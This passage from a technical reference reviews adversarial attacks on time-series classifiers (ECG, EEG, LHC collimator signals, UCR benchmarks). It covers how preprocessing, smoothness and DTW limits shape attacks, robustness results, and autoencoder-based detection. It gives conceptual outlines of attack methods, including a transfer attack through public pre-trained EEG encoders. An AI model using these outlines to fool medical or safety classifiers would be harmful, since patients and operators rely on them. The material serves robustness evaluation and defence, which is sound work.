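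The electrode noise changed the raw recording, but FGSM changed the output of each detector's own preprocessing. The FGSM changes may therefore not correspond to any recording that an electrode could have produced.

### Why a change to normalised data may match no raw signal

The first worked example in this reference used the normalised series $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and a classifier with weights $(0.8, -0.4, 0.2, -0.6)$. FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.1$ changes the series to $(0.9, -0.9, 0.9, -0.9)$ and lowers the score from 2 to 1.8. Z-normalisation always produces a standard deviation of 1, but the attacked series has a standard deviation of 0.9, so no raw series could normalise to it. If the attacker makes the corresponding change to the raw measurements, the preprocessing divides by the smaller standard deviation and restores both the series $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and the score of 2, so the attack has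 no effect.

Most attacks lose only part of their effect in this way. Let $z$ be the normalised series, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the raw series and $\delta$ a small change to the raw series. The normalised series then changes by approximately

$$\Delta z \approx \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\delta - \bar{\delta} - z\,\overline{z\delta}\right),$$

where a bar means the average over time. The second term removes any constant shift, and the third removes any part of the change that only rescales the series.

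An attack on normalised data can also miss changes that are possible in the raw data. In the ECG example, a spike of 1 mV is about 5 standard deviations high. If small changes elsewhere in the recording lower the standard deviation by 4%, the normalised spike rises from 5 to about 5.2. This increase of 0.2 is twice the budget of 0.1, although no raw measurement has moved by more than 0.02 mV.

Padding causes a similar problem. Many networks need inputs of a fixed length, so preprocessing pads shorter series with zeros. *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (Shao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) pads ECGs on both sides to a length of 9,000, so a nine-second recording becomes 2,700 real measurements and 6,300 zeros. An attack on the padded series can change those zeros, but someone who tampers with the recording can't, because preprocessing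 adds them afterwards.

None of this restricts an attacker who can write to the array after preprocessing, but it matters to evaluators who want to know how well a classifier works on data with real noise.

### The CERN study

Fink and colleagues measured how much preprocessing matters in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*. Their classifier helps operators of the Large Hadron Collider align bent crystals that steer stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber. The crystals work only within a narrow range of angles, so operators rotate each crystal while two monitors record beam losses, one near the crystal and one at the absorber. At the right angle, losses near the crystal usually fall and losses at the absorber peak sharply.

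A convolutional network labels each window of the two signals as "channeling" (the crystal is aligned), "partial well" (a weaker effect that operators don't want) or "no channeling". Before classification, the software z-normalises each channel and pads the front with zeros to reach 630 steps. The network's clean accuracy is 93.9% on 296 test windows.

Fink and colleagues were concerned about noise, not sabotage. Electronic noise affects each monitor separately, while fluctuations in the beam affect both together. They therefore gave the attack two budgets:

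$$\delta_{t,c} = \sigma_c\,(0.10\,u_t + 0.02\,v_{t,c}), \qquad |u_t| \leq 1,\ |v_{t,c}| \leq 1.$$

Here $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of channel $c$, $u_t$ is the noise that both channels share at time $t$, and $v_{t,c}$ is the noise in one channel. The limits of 0.10 on $u_t$ and 0.02 on $v_{t,c}$ are meant as a cautious upper limit on the noise in ordinary signals. Together they let each channel move by up to 0.12 standard deviations, but the changes in the two channels can differ by at most 0.04. A single limit of 0.12 per channel would let one channel rise by 0.12 while the other fell by 0.12, which a shared beam fluctuation would not cause.

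To attack the raw signal, they put an extra layer in front of the network. It works as follows:

1. Take the current values of $u$ and $v$ from the attack.
2. Compute $\delta$ and add it to the raw window.
3. Calculate the new mean and standard deviation, and normalise the window with them.
4. Set the padded positions to zero.
5. Pass the result to the network.

Every operation in the layer is differentiable, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $u$ and $v$. A standard PGD attack then only has to keep $u$ and $v$ between −1 and 1. Fink and colleagues could therefore use Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) without changing the libraries' code.

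They also ran versions of the attack that ignored part of the preprocessing or used a single budget. For each version, they compared the robust accuracy the library reported with the robust accuracy after they passed the attacked windows through the real preprocessing and checked them against the limits.

| Attack | Library | Reported | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full layer, two budgets | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
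| Full layer, two budgets | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Mean and standard deviation frozen | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Padded zeros free to change | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| Single budget, preprocessing included | Foolbox | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| Single budget, preprocessing ignored | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

The classifier's accuracy is 83.8% under the full attack, which takes the preprocessing into account. An attack that can change the padding lowers accuracy to 71.6%, but many of its successes are impossible. Filtering these out afterwards raises accuracy to 91.9%, which overstates the classifier's robustness. Many of the attack's changes were to values that the preprocessing resets to zero, and it missed other changes that would have worked. The preprocessing therefore needs to be part of the attack itself.

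With the preprocessing included, using a single budget lowered robust accuracy from 79.4% to 66.9% because the two channels could move independently. The check didn't reject these results, apparently because it tested only the padding and the total limit for each channel.

A window counts as robust under the paper's formula if the attack can't change its predicted label, even if that label was wrong before the attack. The percentages may therefore be slightly higher than the usual robust accuracy.

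Fink and colleagues then continued training the network on windows attacked with PGD. They report that this raised robust accuracy by "up to 18.6%" (percentage points), a figure from the largest budget they tested.

| Shared and separate budgets | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 4.7 |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% | 6.8 |
| 0.20 and 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% | 18.6 |

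The largest relative gain was 47%. But at the perturbation budget derived from real noise, the gain was 6.8 percentage points, or 20 of the 296 windows, and the attack still succeeded on 41. Clean accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.3%, a difference of one window.

Operators watch how the probabilities change as the window slides along the signal, one measurement at a time. An attack on one window might stop working at the next, so Fink and colleagues computed a single perturbation for a whole stretch of signal, with overlapping windows sharing the same altered measurements. This perturbation changed the label from "channeling" to "partial well" across windows 190 to 205. Requiring several neighbouring windows to agree would not have caught the error, and an operator might have missed the correct angle and had to repeat the scan. Fink and colleagues tried this on only one recording, so the result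 shows that such errors are possible but not how common they are.

### Why sign-based noise shows in flat stretches

A perturbation can be small and still look unnatural. FGSM's changes are all the same size, so they form a sawtooth wherever their direction flips from one measurement to the next. *Time series adversarial attacks* (Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) found that BIM often produces a sawtooth as well, because clipping leaves many changes at exactly $-\epsilon$ or $+\epsilon$.

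In the ECG example, the sawtooth jumps by 0.04 mV between neighbouring measurements. This is hard to see on the steep side of a spike, where the voltage may rise by 1 mV over 12 measurements, or about 0.08 mV per measurement. Between heartbeats the signal is almost flat, so the same jumps look like fuzz. A sawtooth that reverses at every measurement has a frequency of 150 Hz, but the recording device keeps only frequencies between 0.5 and 40 Hz, so an attacker would have to add the sawtooth after the device's filter.

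### Smoothness limits

Han and colleagues made the perturbation smooth by averaging it over neighbouring measurements. They kept PGD but applied it to a hidden sequence $\theta$, and added a blurred version of $\theta$ to the ECG:

$$x' = x + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta * K_i$$

Each $K_i$ is a set of bell-shaped weights that add up to one, and $*$ means taking the weighted average around each measurement. The five sets cover between 5 and 19 measurements each. The blurring makes a sawtooth nearly useless, since even a plain average over five measurements shrinks an alternating change of $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/5$. PGD therefore has to find slower changes that still raise the loss.

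The smooth attack changed the diagnosis of 74% of the test ECGs that the network had classified correctly. Two heart and medicine specialists then viewed pairs of original and attacked ECGs, and picked out the attacked one in 95% of pairs for ordinary PGD and 62% for the smooth attack, where guessing would give 50%. The 62% suggests that the specialists could sometimes tell the difference, although Han and colleagues call the smooth examples indistinguishable from real ECGs. More importantly for a fair test, the specialists judged that almost all of the attacked ECGs still belonged to their original class.

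*ECGadv* (2019) surveyed how people perceive changes to a curve, and the results support the use of smoothness. Most participants found perturbations less noticeable when the attack minimised a smoothness measure than when it minimised the $L_2$ norm. Smoothness alone received 59.67% of the votes, and a combination of the two measures did slightly worse.

For the UCR archive, Pialla and colleagues introduced the smooth gradient method (SGM) in *Smooth perturbations for time series adversarial attacks* (2022). SGM looks for the perturbation $r$ that minimises

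$$-D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+r)\big) + \|r\|_2 + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}|r_t - r_{t+1}|.$$

In this formula, $f$ gives the class probabilities. The first term rewards moving them away from their original values, the second penalises large perturbations, and the third penalises jumps. Over ten steps, the jumps in a sawtooth between −0.1 and 0.1 add up to 1.8. A perturbation that stays at −0.1 for five steps and at 0.1 for the next five has a single jump of 0.2.

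On the 128 UCR datasets, Pialla and colleagues found that SGM fooled the InceptionTime network about as often as BIM did. The same attack without the jump penalty did better on almost every dataset, so smoothness weakened the attack. SGM has no fixed budget, so its success rate can't be converted into a robust accuracy at a stated $\epsilon$. In one example from the Beef dataset, SGM's perturbation was the only one the researchers couldn't see, yet it had the largest $L_2$ norm of the attacks compared.

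*Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* gives a possible reason for the loss of strength. Its experiments on the same archive suggest that networks rely heavily on rapid, local changes. On InceptionTime, adding a term that favours high frequencies to an existing attack barely changed the success rate, from 73.6% to 73.8%, but cut the average $L_2$ distance from 1.06 to 0.74. A test that allows only smooth perturbations may miss such weaknesses.

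Smoothness also matters less if nobody looks at the data. Shao and colleagues point out that clinicians don't check the ECGs that wearable devices collect, and that most users couldn't recognise an attacked one. Ordinary PGD with a small budget could be a realistic threat there.

### Dynamic time warping

All the measures so far compare values at the same time step, so a small delay can look like a large change. For example, $x = (0, 1, 0, 0)$ and $x' = (0, 0, 1, 0)$ have the same peak one step apart, but the $L_\infty$ distance between them is 1, as large as if the peak had disappeared.

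Dynamic time warping (DTW) can match a measurement in one series to one or more measurements at other time steps in a second series, as long as the matches stay in order. It fills in a table of costs, with one cell for each pair of measurements. The cost in a cell is the gap between its two measurements, $|x_i - x'_j|$, plus the smallest cost among the cells above, to the left, and diagonally above to the left. The top left cell has no such neighbours, so its cost is $|x_1 - x'_1|$. The DTW distance is the value in the bottom right cell.

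| | $x'_1 = 0$ | $x'_2 = 0$ | $x'_3 = 1$ | $x'_4 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | **0** | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| $x_3 = 0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| $x_4 = 0$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | **0** |

The bold cells show the cheapest path, which matches the two peaks. The DTW distance is 0.

In *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) proposed using dynamic time warping (DTW) distance to limit the size of attacks. They argue that ordinary distances can allow changes so large that the series really belongs to another class. In WISDM, a dataset of human activities, some series from different classes were no more than 2 apart in $L_2$ distance, and FGSM and PGD needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of series.

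They also prove that, for the same numerical limit, DTW allows every series that the squared Euclidean distance allows, and more. DTW uses the path with the smallest total distance, and one of the paths it considers matches each measurement with its counterpart at the same time step. The DTW distance therefore can't exceed the squared Euclidean distance. A DTW limit can expose weaknesses that a Euclidean limit would miss, but it is also looser, and a higher success rate under it doesn't show that the extra changes are realistic.

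Timing is often part of what a classifier should detect. Clifford and colleagues describe methods that recognise atrial fibrillation by irregular intervals between heartbeats. If the signal between beats is flat, DTW can stretch or shorten those intervals without adding to the distance. An attacker could then make a regular rhythm irregular with a DTW distance of almost zero, and the classifier would be right to change its label.

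DTW also takes a lot of computation. Comparing two 9,000-step ECGs requires a table of 81 million cells, and an iterative attack would have to fill it in again at every step. The distance isn't differentiable either, so gradient attacks need an approximation. Belkhouja and colleagues avoid both problems by choosing a random alignment path in advance and limiting the distance along it. That distance is never smaller than the DTW distance, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the series. Their targeted attack succeeded on every input when they knew the network's weights. However, paths that match a few measurements with very many others produced series that no longer resembled the original, so they had to exclude the most extreme paths.

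Pialla and colleagues used DTW differently, to check whether SGM had changed a series' true class. They gave each attacked series the label of its nearest neighbour by DTW distance. On most of the roughly 20 datasets, the majority of series kept the same label. On three, all the attacked series received a single label, and Pialla and colleagues concluded that the true class had changed. This evidence is indirect, because the nearest-neighbour method is itself a classifier and can make mistakes. Asking specialists, as Han and colleagues did, is more convincing where specialists can read the data.

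### Statistical features and learned representations

Belkhouja and Doppa's *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (2022) limits how much an attack may change summary statistics of the series. Within those limits, the attack can use polynomial transformations, which calculate new values from powers of the old ones, as in $a + bx + cx^2$. These allow a wider range of changes than adding a perturbation. The framework can also certify robustness.

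Statistical limits suit signals for which an engineer already monitors quantities such as the average level or amount of variation. They are quick to compute and easy to explain, but very different series can have the same statistics. For example, $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1, -1, 1)$ have the same mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum, although every value has the opposite sign. The limits are useful only if the chosen statistics capture what distinguishes the classes.

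Another approach is to let a network learn what realistic signals look like. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) describes an attack that compresses an ECG into a short code, changes the code and uses a decoder to turn it back into an ECG. The decoder has learned from real ECGs, so its output should look more natural than a raw signal with noise added. But the budget applies to the code, which has no physical unit, and the decoder may alter the signal even when the code stays the same. An evaluator would still have to compare the output with the original ECG to measure the change in millivolts.

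## How far the attacks reduce accuracy

In the 2019 benchmark by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, FGSM cut a deep network's average accuracy on 85 UCR datasets from 83.2% to 40.0%, and BIM cut it to 27.3%. Neither attack changed any measurement by more than 0.1. Later studies of other classifiers report anything from a loss of a few percentage points to almost complete failure, because both the classifiers and the tests differ.

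### The benchmark on 85 datasets

For their benchmark, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained a separate ResNet on each dataset's training series and attacked only the test series. They report average accuracy reductions of 43.2% for FGSM and 56.89% for BIM. These are percentage points. For example, BIM lowered accuracy on Beef from 76.7% to 10.0%, which they report as a 66.7% reduction. The accuracies they published for every dataset alongside their code give an average fall of 55.89 points for BIM, so 56.89 is probably a misprint. As a share of the starting accuracy, FGSM removed 52% and BIM 67%.

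BIM reduced accuracy more than FGSM on 77 datasets and less on four, with four ties. The paper compares the attacks with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods by size and checks whether they favor one method more consistently than chance would explain. The p-value was at most $10^{-15}$. BIM lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 points more than FGSM, but the gap varied widely. On wafer, a semiconductor manufacturing dataset, accuracy was 86.6% under FGSM and 7.3% under BIM, so testing only with FGSM would have made the classifier seem fairly safe.

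On FordA, the engine-noise dataset, BIM reduced accuracy to nearly zero as the budget grew, but FGSM became less effective at large budgets.

The paper's best-known example is the Ham dataset, where the task is to tell Spanish from French dry-cured ham. According to the paper's text, BIM lowered accuracy from 80% to 21%, but the published table gives 20.0% for BIM and 21.0% for FGSM, a difference of one test series.

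Even 20% probably overstates how well the classifier withstands the attack. The attacks worked from the predicted labels, so with two classes an attack that flips every prediction also corrects every mistake, and an accuracy of 80% becomes exactly 20%. Under BIM, the accuracies before and after the attack also add up to exactly 100% on six other two-class datasets (BeetleFly, Herring, MiddlePhalanxOutlineCorrect, Strawberry, Wine and yoga). Seven such matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so BIM probably flipped every prediction on these datasets. If so, robust accuracy would be zero if the network's original mistakes still counted as errors.

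The same effect may explain the one dataset where the attacks raised accuracy. On DiatomSizeReduction, the smallest in the archive, the overfitted ResNet's accuracy rose from only 30.1% to 46.7% after FGSM.

### Why some datasets resisted

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues linked resistance against attacks with short series and with simulated data. They suggested that people had designed the simulated data around shapes that small changes can't disguise. The published accuracies and the series lengths listed in *The UCR Time Series Classification Archive* (Dau, Keogh and colleagues, 2018) make it possible to test both ideas.

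| Dataset | Steps | Simulated | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two_Patterns | 128 | yes | 100% | 96.7% |
| synthetic_control | 60 | yes | 100% | 94.0% |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 24 | no | 95.9% | 91.6% |
| CBF | 128 | yes | 98.9% | 84.8% |
| ShapeletSim | 500 | yes | 100% | 36.1% |
| MALLAT | 1,024 | yes | 96.6% | 4.6% |
| TwoLeadECG | 82 | no | 100% | 0.4% |

The attacks also reduce accuracy on MALLAT and ShapeletSim, although both datasets are simulated. Their series are much longer than those in the simulated datasets on which the attacks had little effect, which suggests that length matters more than whether the data is simulated.

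Length seems to matter among the shortest series. On the four shortest datasets, which have between 24 and 70 steps, accuracy stayed at 82% or higher under BIM. The next twelve have 80 to 84 steps, and on eleven of them accuracy fell to 20.7% or lower. Ten of those eleven contain outlines of finger bones, so they are not independent cases. Even so, ten or fifteen extra measurements seem unlikely to make such a difference on their own.

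Perfect accuracy before an attack does not guarantee robustness either. ResNet classified seven of the 85 datasets perfectly before the attack, but its accuracy on them under BIM ranged from 0.4% to 96.7%. A classifier can label every test series correctly even when many of them lie close to the boundary between classes. A classifier that resists an attack at $\epsilon = 0.1$ can also fail at a larger $\epsilon$. In the paper's example from ItalyPowerDemand, FGSM succeeded once $\epsilon$ reached 0.3.

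### Transfer to another network

To test transfer, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran the series altered for ResNet through a fully convolutional network (FCN). FGSM lowered FCN's average accuracy by 38.2 points, which is 88% of the drop it caused on ResNet. BIM lowered it by 42.8 points, or 77% of its drop on ResNet. BIM was still the stronger attack on FCN, but it may lose more of its effect in transfer because it fits its perturbation more closely to one network.

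The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset and attack | ResNet under attack | FCN, clean | FCN, same altered series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adiac, BIM | 1.5% | 84.7% | 2.0% |
| FordB, BIM | 14.3% | 88.2% | 67.7% |
| ECG5000, BIM | 36.4% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| Meat, FGSM | 35.0% | 81.7% | 1.7% |

On the Meat dataset, the perturbations reduced accuracy more on the network they were not computed for. An attacker who can't query the target therefore can't easily tell whether a particular attack will transfer. The two networks also have similar architectures, so these results are weak evidence about transfer to a recurrent network or a transformer.

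Ismail Fawaz and colleagues released the altered series so that others could test their own classifiers on them. For any other network, this tests only whether the attack transfers, so high accuracy on these series is much weaker evidence of robustness than high accuracy under an attack computed against that network.

### Recurrent and convolutional networks on one EEG recording

Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, attacked seven kinds of network, including three recurrent ones (the plain RNN, the LSTM and the GRU). Their only classification task was to tell from brain activity (EEG) whether a person's eyes were open or closed, and all the data came from one 117-second recording.

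| Network | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 82% | 59% | 72% | 62% |
| Stacked LSTM | 82% | 62% | 74% | 67% |
| GRU | 81% | 59% | 74% | 61% |
| RNN | 75% | 65% | 73% | 66% |
| CNN | 77% | 66% | 74% | 65% |
| CNN-LSTM | 76% | 54% | 69% | 59% |
| ConvLSTM | 79% | 61% | 75% | 56% |

On average, accuracy fell by 18 points under FGSM, 17 under PGD and only 6 under BIM. Galib and Bashyal conclude that FGSM is by far the strongest attack, and suggest that BIM did badly because it starts from the original series, but FGSM starts there too. A more likely explanation is that they tuned the settings separately for each attack and model, with budgets from 0.1 to 0.3 and step sizes from 0.1 to 0.2. If BIM had a smaller budget than FGSM, the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

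They also name the GRU and the RNN as the most vulnerable models across the classification task and five forecasting tasks. On the classification task alone, the RNN lost the least accuracy under all three attacks, but it also had the lowest clean accuracy, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

### Self-supervised encoders

A self-supervised encoder learns to turn a series into features without using class labels, and a simpler classifier then learns to predict the label from those features. Kroll (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tested three such encoders on 128 UCR datasets, with a support vector machine (SVM) as the final classifier. Series2Vec learns to predict how similar two series are. TS2Vec learns to give the same moment similar features in differently cropped and masked copies of a series. TS-TCC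 also compares altered copies of a series, and it learns to predict later features from earlier ones.

The series were z-normalised and the budget was 0.1, as in the ResNet benchmark. Kroll also ran two attacks that don't use the target's gradients. The transfer attack runs PGD on a surrogate model trained on a separate part of the training data. The other attack, differential evolution, repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate perturbations, keeps those that cause more errors, and adds the best one to every test series.

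| Average accuracy | Series2Vec | TS2Vec | TS-TCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.4% | 76.7% | 68.6% |
| FGSM | 64.3% | 71.0% | 60.7% |
| BIM | 56.5% | 70.9% | 63.2% |
| PGD | 51.9% | 71.1% | 55.0% |
| Transfer, strongest surrogate | 61.4% | 70.6% | 54.5% |
| Differential evolution | 50.7% | 71.1% | 61.2% |

TS2Vec's average accuracy never fell by more than 6.1 points, which Kroll attributes to the way the encoder compares features at several time scales. All three encoders seem far more robust than the 2019 ResNet, but there are signs that the gradient attacks didn't work properly.

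On TS-TCC, BIM reduced average accuracy less than FGSM did, although Kroll writes that attack strength rose from FGSM to BIM to PGD on every encoder. Attacks computed on a second copy of TS-TCC, trained on a small, separate set of series, were also slightly stronger than PGD on the target itself. This is unexpected because the target's own gradients should be a better guide for attacking it. The thesis suggests that these gradients are misleading, a problem known as obfuscated gradients. It occurs when the loss surface is so jagged or so flat that the gradient doesn't point towards nearby inputs that the model misclassifies.

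The differential evolution results raise a similar doubt about Series2Vec. This attack adds the same smoothed perturbation to every series, yet it reduced accuracy more than PGD, which computes a new perturbation for each one. A well-tuned PGD attack should have done at least as well. For TS2Vec, using many steps instead of one made the attack barely more effective, which could mean that the encoder is robust or that the gradients were of little use. The SVM adds to the uncertainty, because an attack whose loss leaves out the SVM doesn't target the classifier that makes the decision. The table therefore gives an upper limit on each encoder's robustness, which could be much lower.

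The loss of accuracy depends on the model as well as the dataset. On ItalyPowerDemand, PGD reduced Series2Vec's accuracy from 93% to 76% but left TS2Vec's at 95%. BIM lowered the 2019 ResNet's accuracy on the same dataset by about 4 points.

### One step or ten

*GENADA* compares FGSM with ten-step BIM, which it calls iFGSM, on three two-class UCR datasets. The classifiers are an LSTM, a convolutional network called ResCNN, and a transformer called PatchTST, which reads a series in short patches. The study also uses a state-space model, S4, but only to generate perturbations, so it doesn't show how robust state-space classifiers are. The budget is between 0.3 and 0.4. The figures below are fooling rates, the share of series whose predicted label changed.

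| Classifier | PowerCons: FGSM / BIM | GunPoint: FGSM / BIM | Strawberry: FGSM / BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 36.1% / 11.3% | 53.3% / 82.0% | 82.4% / 87.3% |
| PatchTST | 38.2% / 67.4% | 87.6% / 96.9% | 62.9% / 89.3% |
| ResCNN | 38.2% / 88.7% | 6.4% / 98.9% | 22.7% / 96.9% |

BIM reduced accuracy more than FGSM in eight of the nine cases, sometimes far more. ResCNN would have seemed very robust on GunPoint if tested only with FGSM, but ten steps of BIM could change almost every predicted label.

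The exception is the LSTM on PowerCons, which BIM fooled on only 11.3% of series. Another attack in the same study fooled the same classifier on 67.4% by training a separate network, the generator, to produce perturbations and applying it several times in a row. BIM's low success rate therefore comes from its settings or the LSTM's gradients rather than from robustness.

The generator's main advantage is speed. Once trained, it needs no backpropagation, and its single-step version produces a perturbation in one forward pass. *GENADA* reports that the generators were the fastest of the attacks, but shows the times only as points on a plot. Training a generator took up to 200 epochs, so the method saves time only when attacking many series.

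Averaged over the nine cases, BIM had a fooling rate of 80%, compared with 71% for the faster single-step generator and 48% for FGSM. The generator's figure is slightly inflated because it uses the best of several generator designs in each case.

### Random noise of the same size

Accuracy may fall under attack because the attack has found a harmful direction, or because the classifier is so fragile that any disturbance as large as the attack's would cause errors. Adding random noise of the same size to the inputs can distinguish between these causes, but none of the four studies above reports such a test.

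An easy test is to add either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ to each measurement with equal probability, classify the altered series, and average the accuracy over several repetitions. This noise has the same $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ size as an FGSM perturbation. Noise drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ would be too weak for a fair comparison because its typical size is only $\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$, or about $0.58\epsilon$. If random signs reduced accuracy from 90% to 85% and FGSM reduced it to 40%, the direction of the change would account for 45 of the 50 points lost. If random signs reduced it to 50%, the classifier would have a problem with ordinary sensor noise, and the attack would be a minor concern.

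A rough comparison is possible with Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, who added white noise to EEG recordings. They tested large networks pre-trained on many recordings and then adapted to particular tasks, along with one small network trained from scratch. Their strongest noise, apart from one extra test, had a signal-to-noise ratio of −5 decibels:

$$20 \log_{10}\frac{\sigma_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}} = -5, \qquad \sigma_{\text{noise}} \approx 1.78\,\sigma_{\text{signal}}.$$

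This is about 18 times the size of an FGSM perturbation with a budget of 0.1 on a z-normalised series. The most resistant network still lost only 6.3 points of accuracy on average over eight datasets, and the others lost between 11.9 and 20.1. FGSM reduced ResNet's accuracy by 43 points with far smaller changes. The networks and data are different, so the results can't be compared as a ratio, but they support the view that a perturbation's direction matters much more than its size.

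Širca and colleagues also found that resistance to one kind of disturbance doesn't carry over to another. The network most resistant to noise lost the most accuracy when they set randomly chosen channels to zero.

### Attacks through public pre-trained encoders

Developers often start from a public pre-trained encoder, adapt it to their own task and keep the result private. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, show that an attacker can exploit this without ever querying the private classifier. The attacker needs the public encoder and a few labelled recordings of the same task, and proceeds as follows:

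1. Pass the labelled recordings through the public encoder and average the features for each class. This gives one typical feature vector, or prototype, per class.
2. Pass the recording to be attacked through the encoder, and score each class by the cosine similarity between the recording's features and the class prototype.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities with softmax and calculate the cross-entropy loss.
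4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the recording and take one FGSM step.

The prototypes replace the private classifier's final layer. Features that vary a lot between recordings of the same class could distort the similarities, so the method first rescales them to reduce their influence.

Cong and colleagues tested the attack on three EEG tasks and four public encoders. It transferred to classifiers that kept the encoder fixed and to those that had retrained all of its weights. It also did consistently better than attacks that only push a recording's features away from their original values. Transfer is less surprising here than between unrelated networks, because the private model starts as a copy of the public one. Still, keeping the adapted weights secret offers limited protection.

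Most attacks on general-purpose time series models target forecasting. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used PGD and black-box attacks on six of these models, including TimesFM and Chronos. Small changes to the input could reverse or shift the predicted trend. Forecasts have no class labels, so the size of these errors is weak evidence of how often the same models would misclassify a series.

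### Why the percentages can't be ranked

TS2Vec's loss of 6 points and ResNet's loss of 56 are not enough to conclude that TS2Vec is safer, because results can conflict even between studies that share a dataset. On GunPoint, FGSM with a budget of 0.1 cut the 2019 ResNet's accuracy from 99.3% to 31.3%. In *GENADA*, FGSM had at least three times that budget and changed only 6.4% of ResCNN's predictions, which makes ResCNN look much safer. But BIM left ResNet with 6.7% accuracy and changed 98.9% of ResCNN's predictions, so both networks failed almost completely.

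The same value of $\epsilon$ can also allow very different changes. Zhang and colleagues multiply $\epsilon$ by the variance of the input, whereas a budget on z-normalised data scales with the standard deviation. Variance depends on the square of the unit, so the change their rule permits depends on the unit in which the data are recorded. For an ECG with a standard deviation of 0.2 mV and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the variance in millivolts is 0.04 and each measurement can move by 0.004 mV. In microvolts, the variance is 40,000 and each measurement can move by 4,000 microvolts, or 4 mV, which is a thousand times more for the same recording. The two rules agree if the series is z-normalised first, because its variance is then 1.

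The severity of a drop in accuracy also depends on the starting accuracy. Under BIM, ResNet fell 25.3 points from 37.8% on InlineSkate and 23.6 points from 92.4% on MoteStrain, so it lost two thirds of its correct answers on InlineSkate and a quarter on MoteStrain. Kroll therefore reports relative losses next to absolute ones. The headline figure of 8% for TS2Vec is a relative loss, while the 43.2% and 56.89% from the ResNet benchmark are drops in percentage points.

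Fooling rates differ from both accuracy measures because they also count a wrong prediction that becomes right as a successful attack. If BIM did flip every predicted label on Ham, a study could correctly report a fooling rate of 100%, an accuracy under attack of 20%, or a robust accuracy of zero.

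## Detecting attacked series with an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. If trained only on unaltered series, it should rebuild new unaltered series well and attacked ones less well, so a poor reconstruction can indicate an attack. Meng and Chen (2017) used this idea in *MagNet*, a defence for image classifiers, and others have since adapted it to time series. The method leaves the classifier unchanged and needs no attacked examples.

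This detection method depends on natural inputs being a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. Most lists of 286 numbers look nothing like a coffee spectrograph, and the autoencoder learns the regularities of those that do. An adversarial perturbation tends to break some of those regularities, and the autoencoder was not trained to reproduce such perturbations.

### From clean series to a decision

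1. Choose an encoder $e$, which turns a series of $T$ steps into a code of $d$ numbers, and a decoder $g$, which turns the code back into a series, $\hat{x} = g(e(x))$.
2. Train both on clean series to minimise the average squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$.
3. Compute one or more scores for clean series that took no part in the training.
4. For each score, set a threshold that lets through a chosen share of these held-out series, such as 95%. This share is the clean pass rate.
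5. Score every incoming series and flag it if any score exceeds its threshold.
6. Reject the flagged series, or give the classifier its reconstruction instead. An autoencoder in this second role is a reformer.

*Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a nearly identical method as a standard way to find anomalies of any kind. Because the method isn't specific to attacks, it can also flag faults and unusual but genuine data.

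The code must be short enough that the autoencoder can't copy the perturbation along with the signal, but long enough for it to reconstruct clean series well. In *Securing Deep Learning Models with Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection*, Kühne, März and Gühmann (2021) started with a code of two numbers and lengthened it until their detector accepted at least 90% of the training series and the classifier's error on the accepted series was no higher than usual. The resulting codes for six multivariate datasets had 3 to 12 numbers. Twelve were enough for the Cricket dataset, where each series has 7,182 measurements (six channels of 1,197 steps).

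An autoencoder does not need a short code. For small colour photographs, Meng and Chen used one that never shrinks the image. They added slight random noise to the training images, so the network had to learn to clean its input instead of copying it.

A detector trained only on clean data isn't tied to one attack. Vinitha and Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Hybrid VAE-Transformer-based multi-task learning for cyberattack detection and fault classification*, instead trained networks on labelled examples of each type of attack, including FGSM and PGD, using sensor data from electric vehicles. Their networks combine an autoencoder with layers that classify the type of attack. The best network separated attacked from normal data almost perfectly, and PGD caused most of the remaining errors. But such a detector may fail on attacks missing from its training data. Meng and Chen describe an earlier one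 that raised many false alarms when trained on slight perturbations, and missed slight perturbations when trained on large ones.

The results of Kühne and colleagues show why the threshold should come from held-out series. They set one threshold so that 90% of the training series passed, and then applied it to clean test series:

| Dataset | Training series | Clean test series that passed |
|---|---|---|
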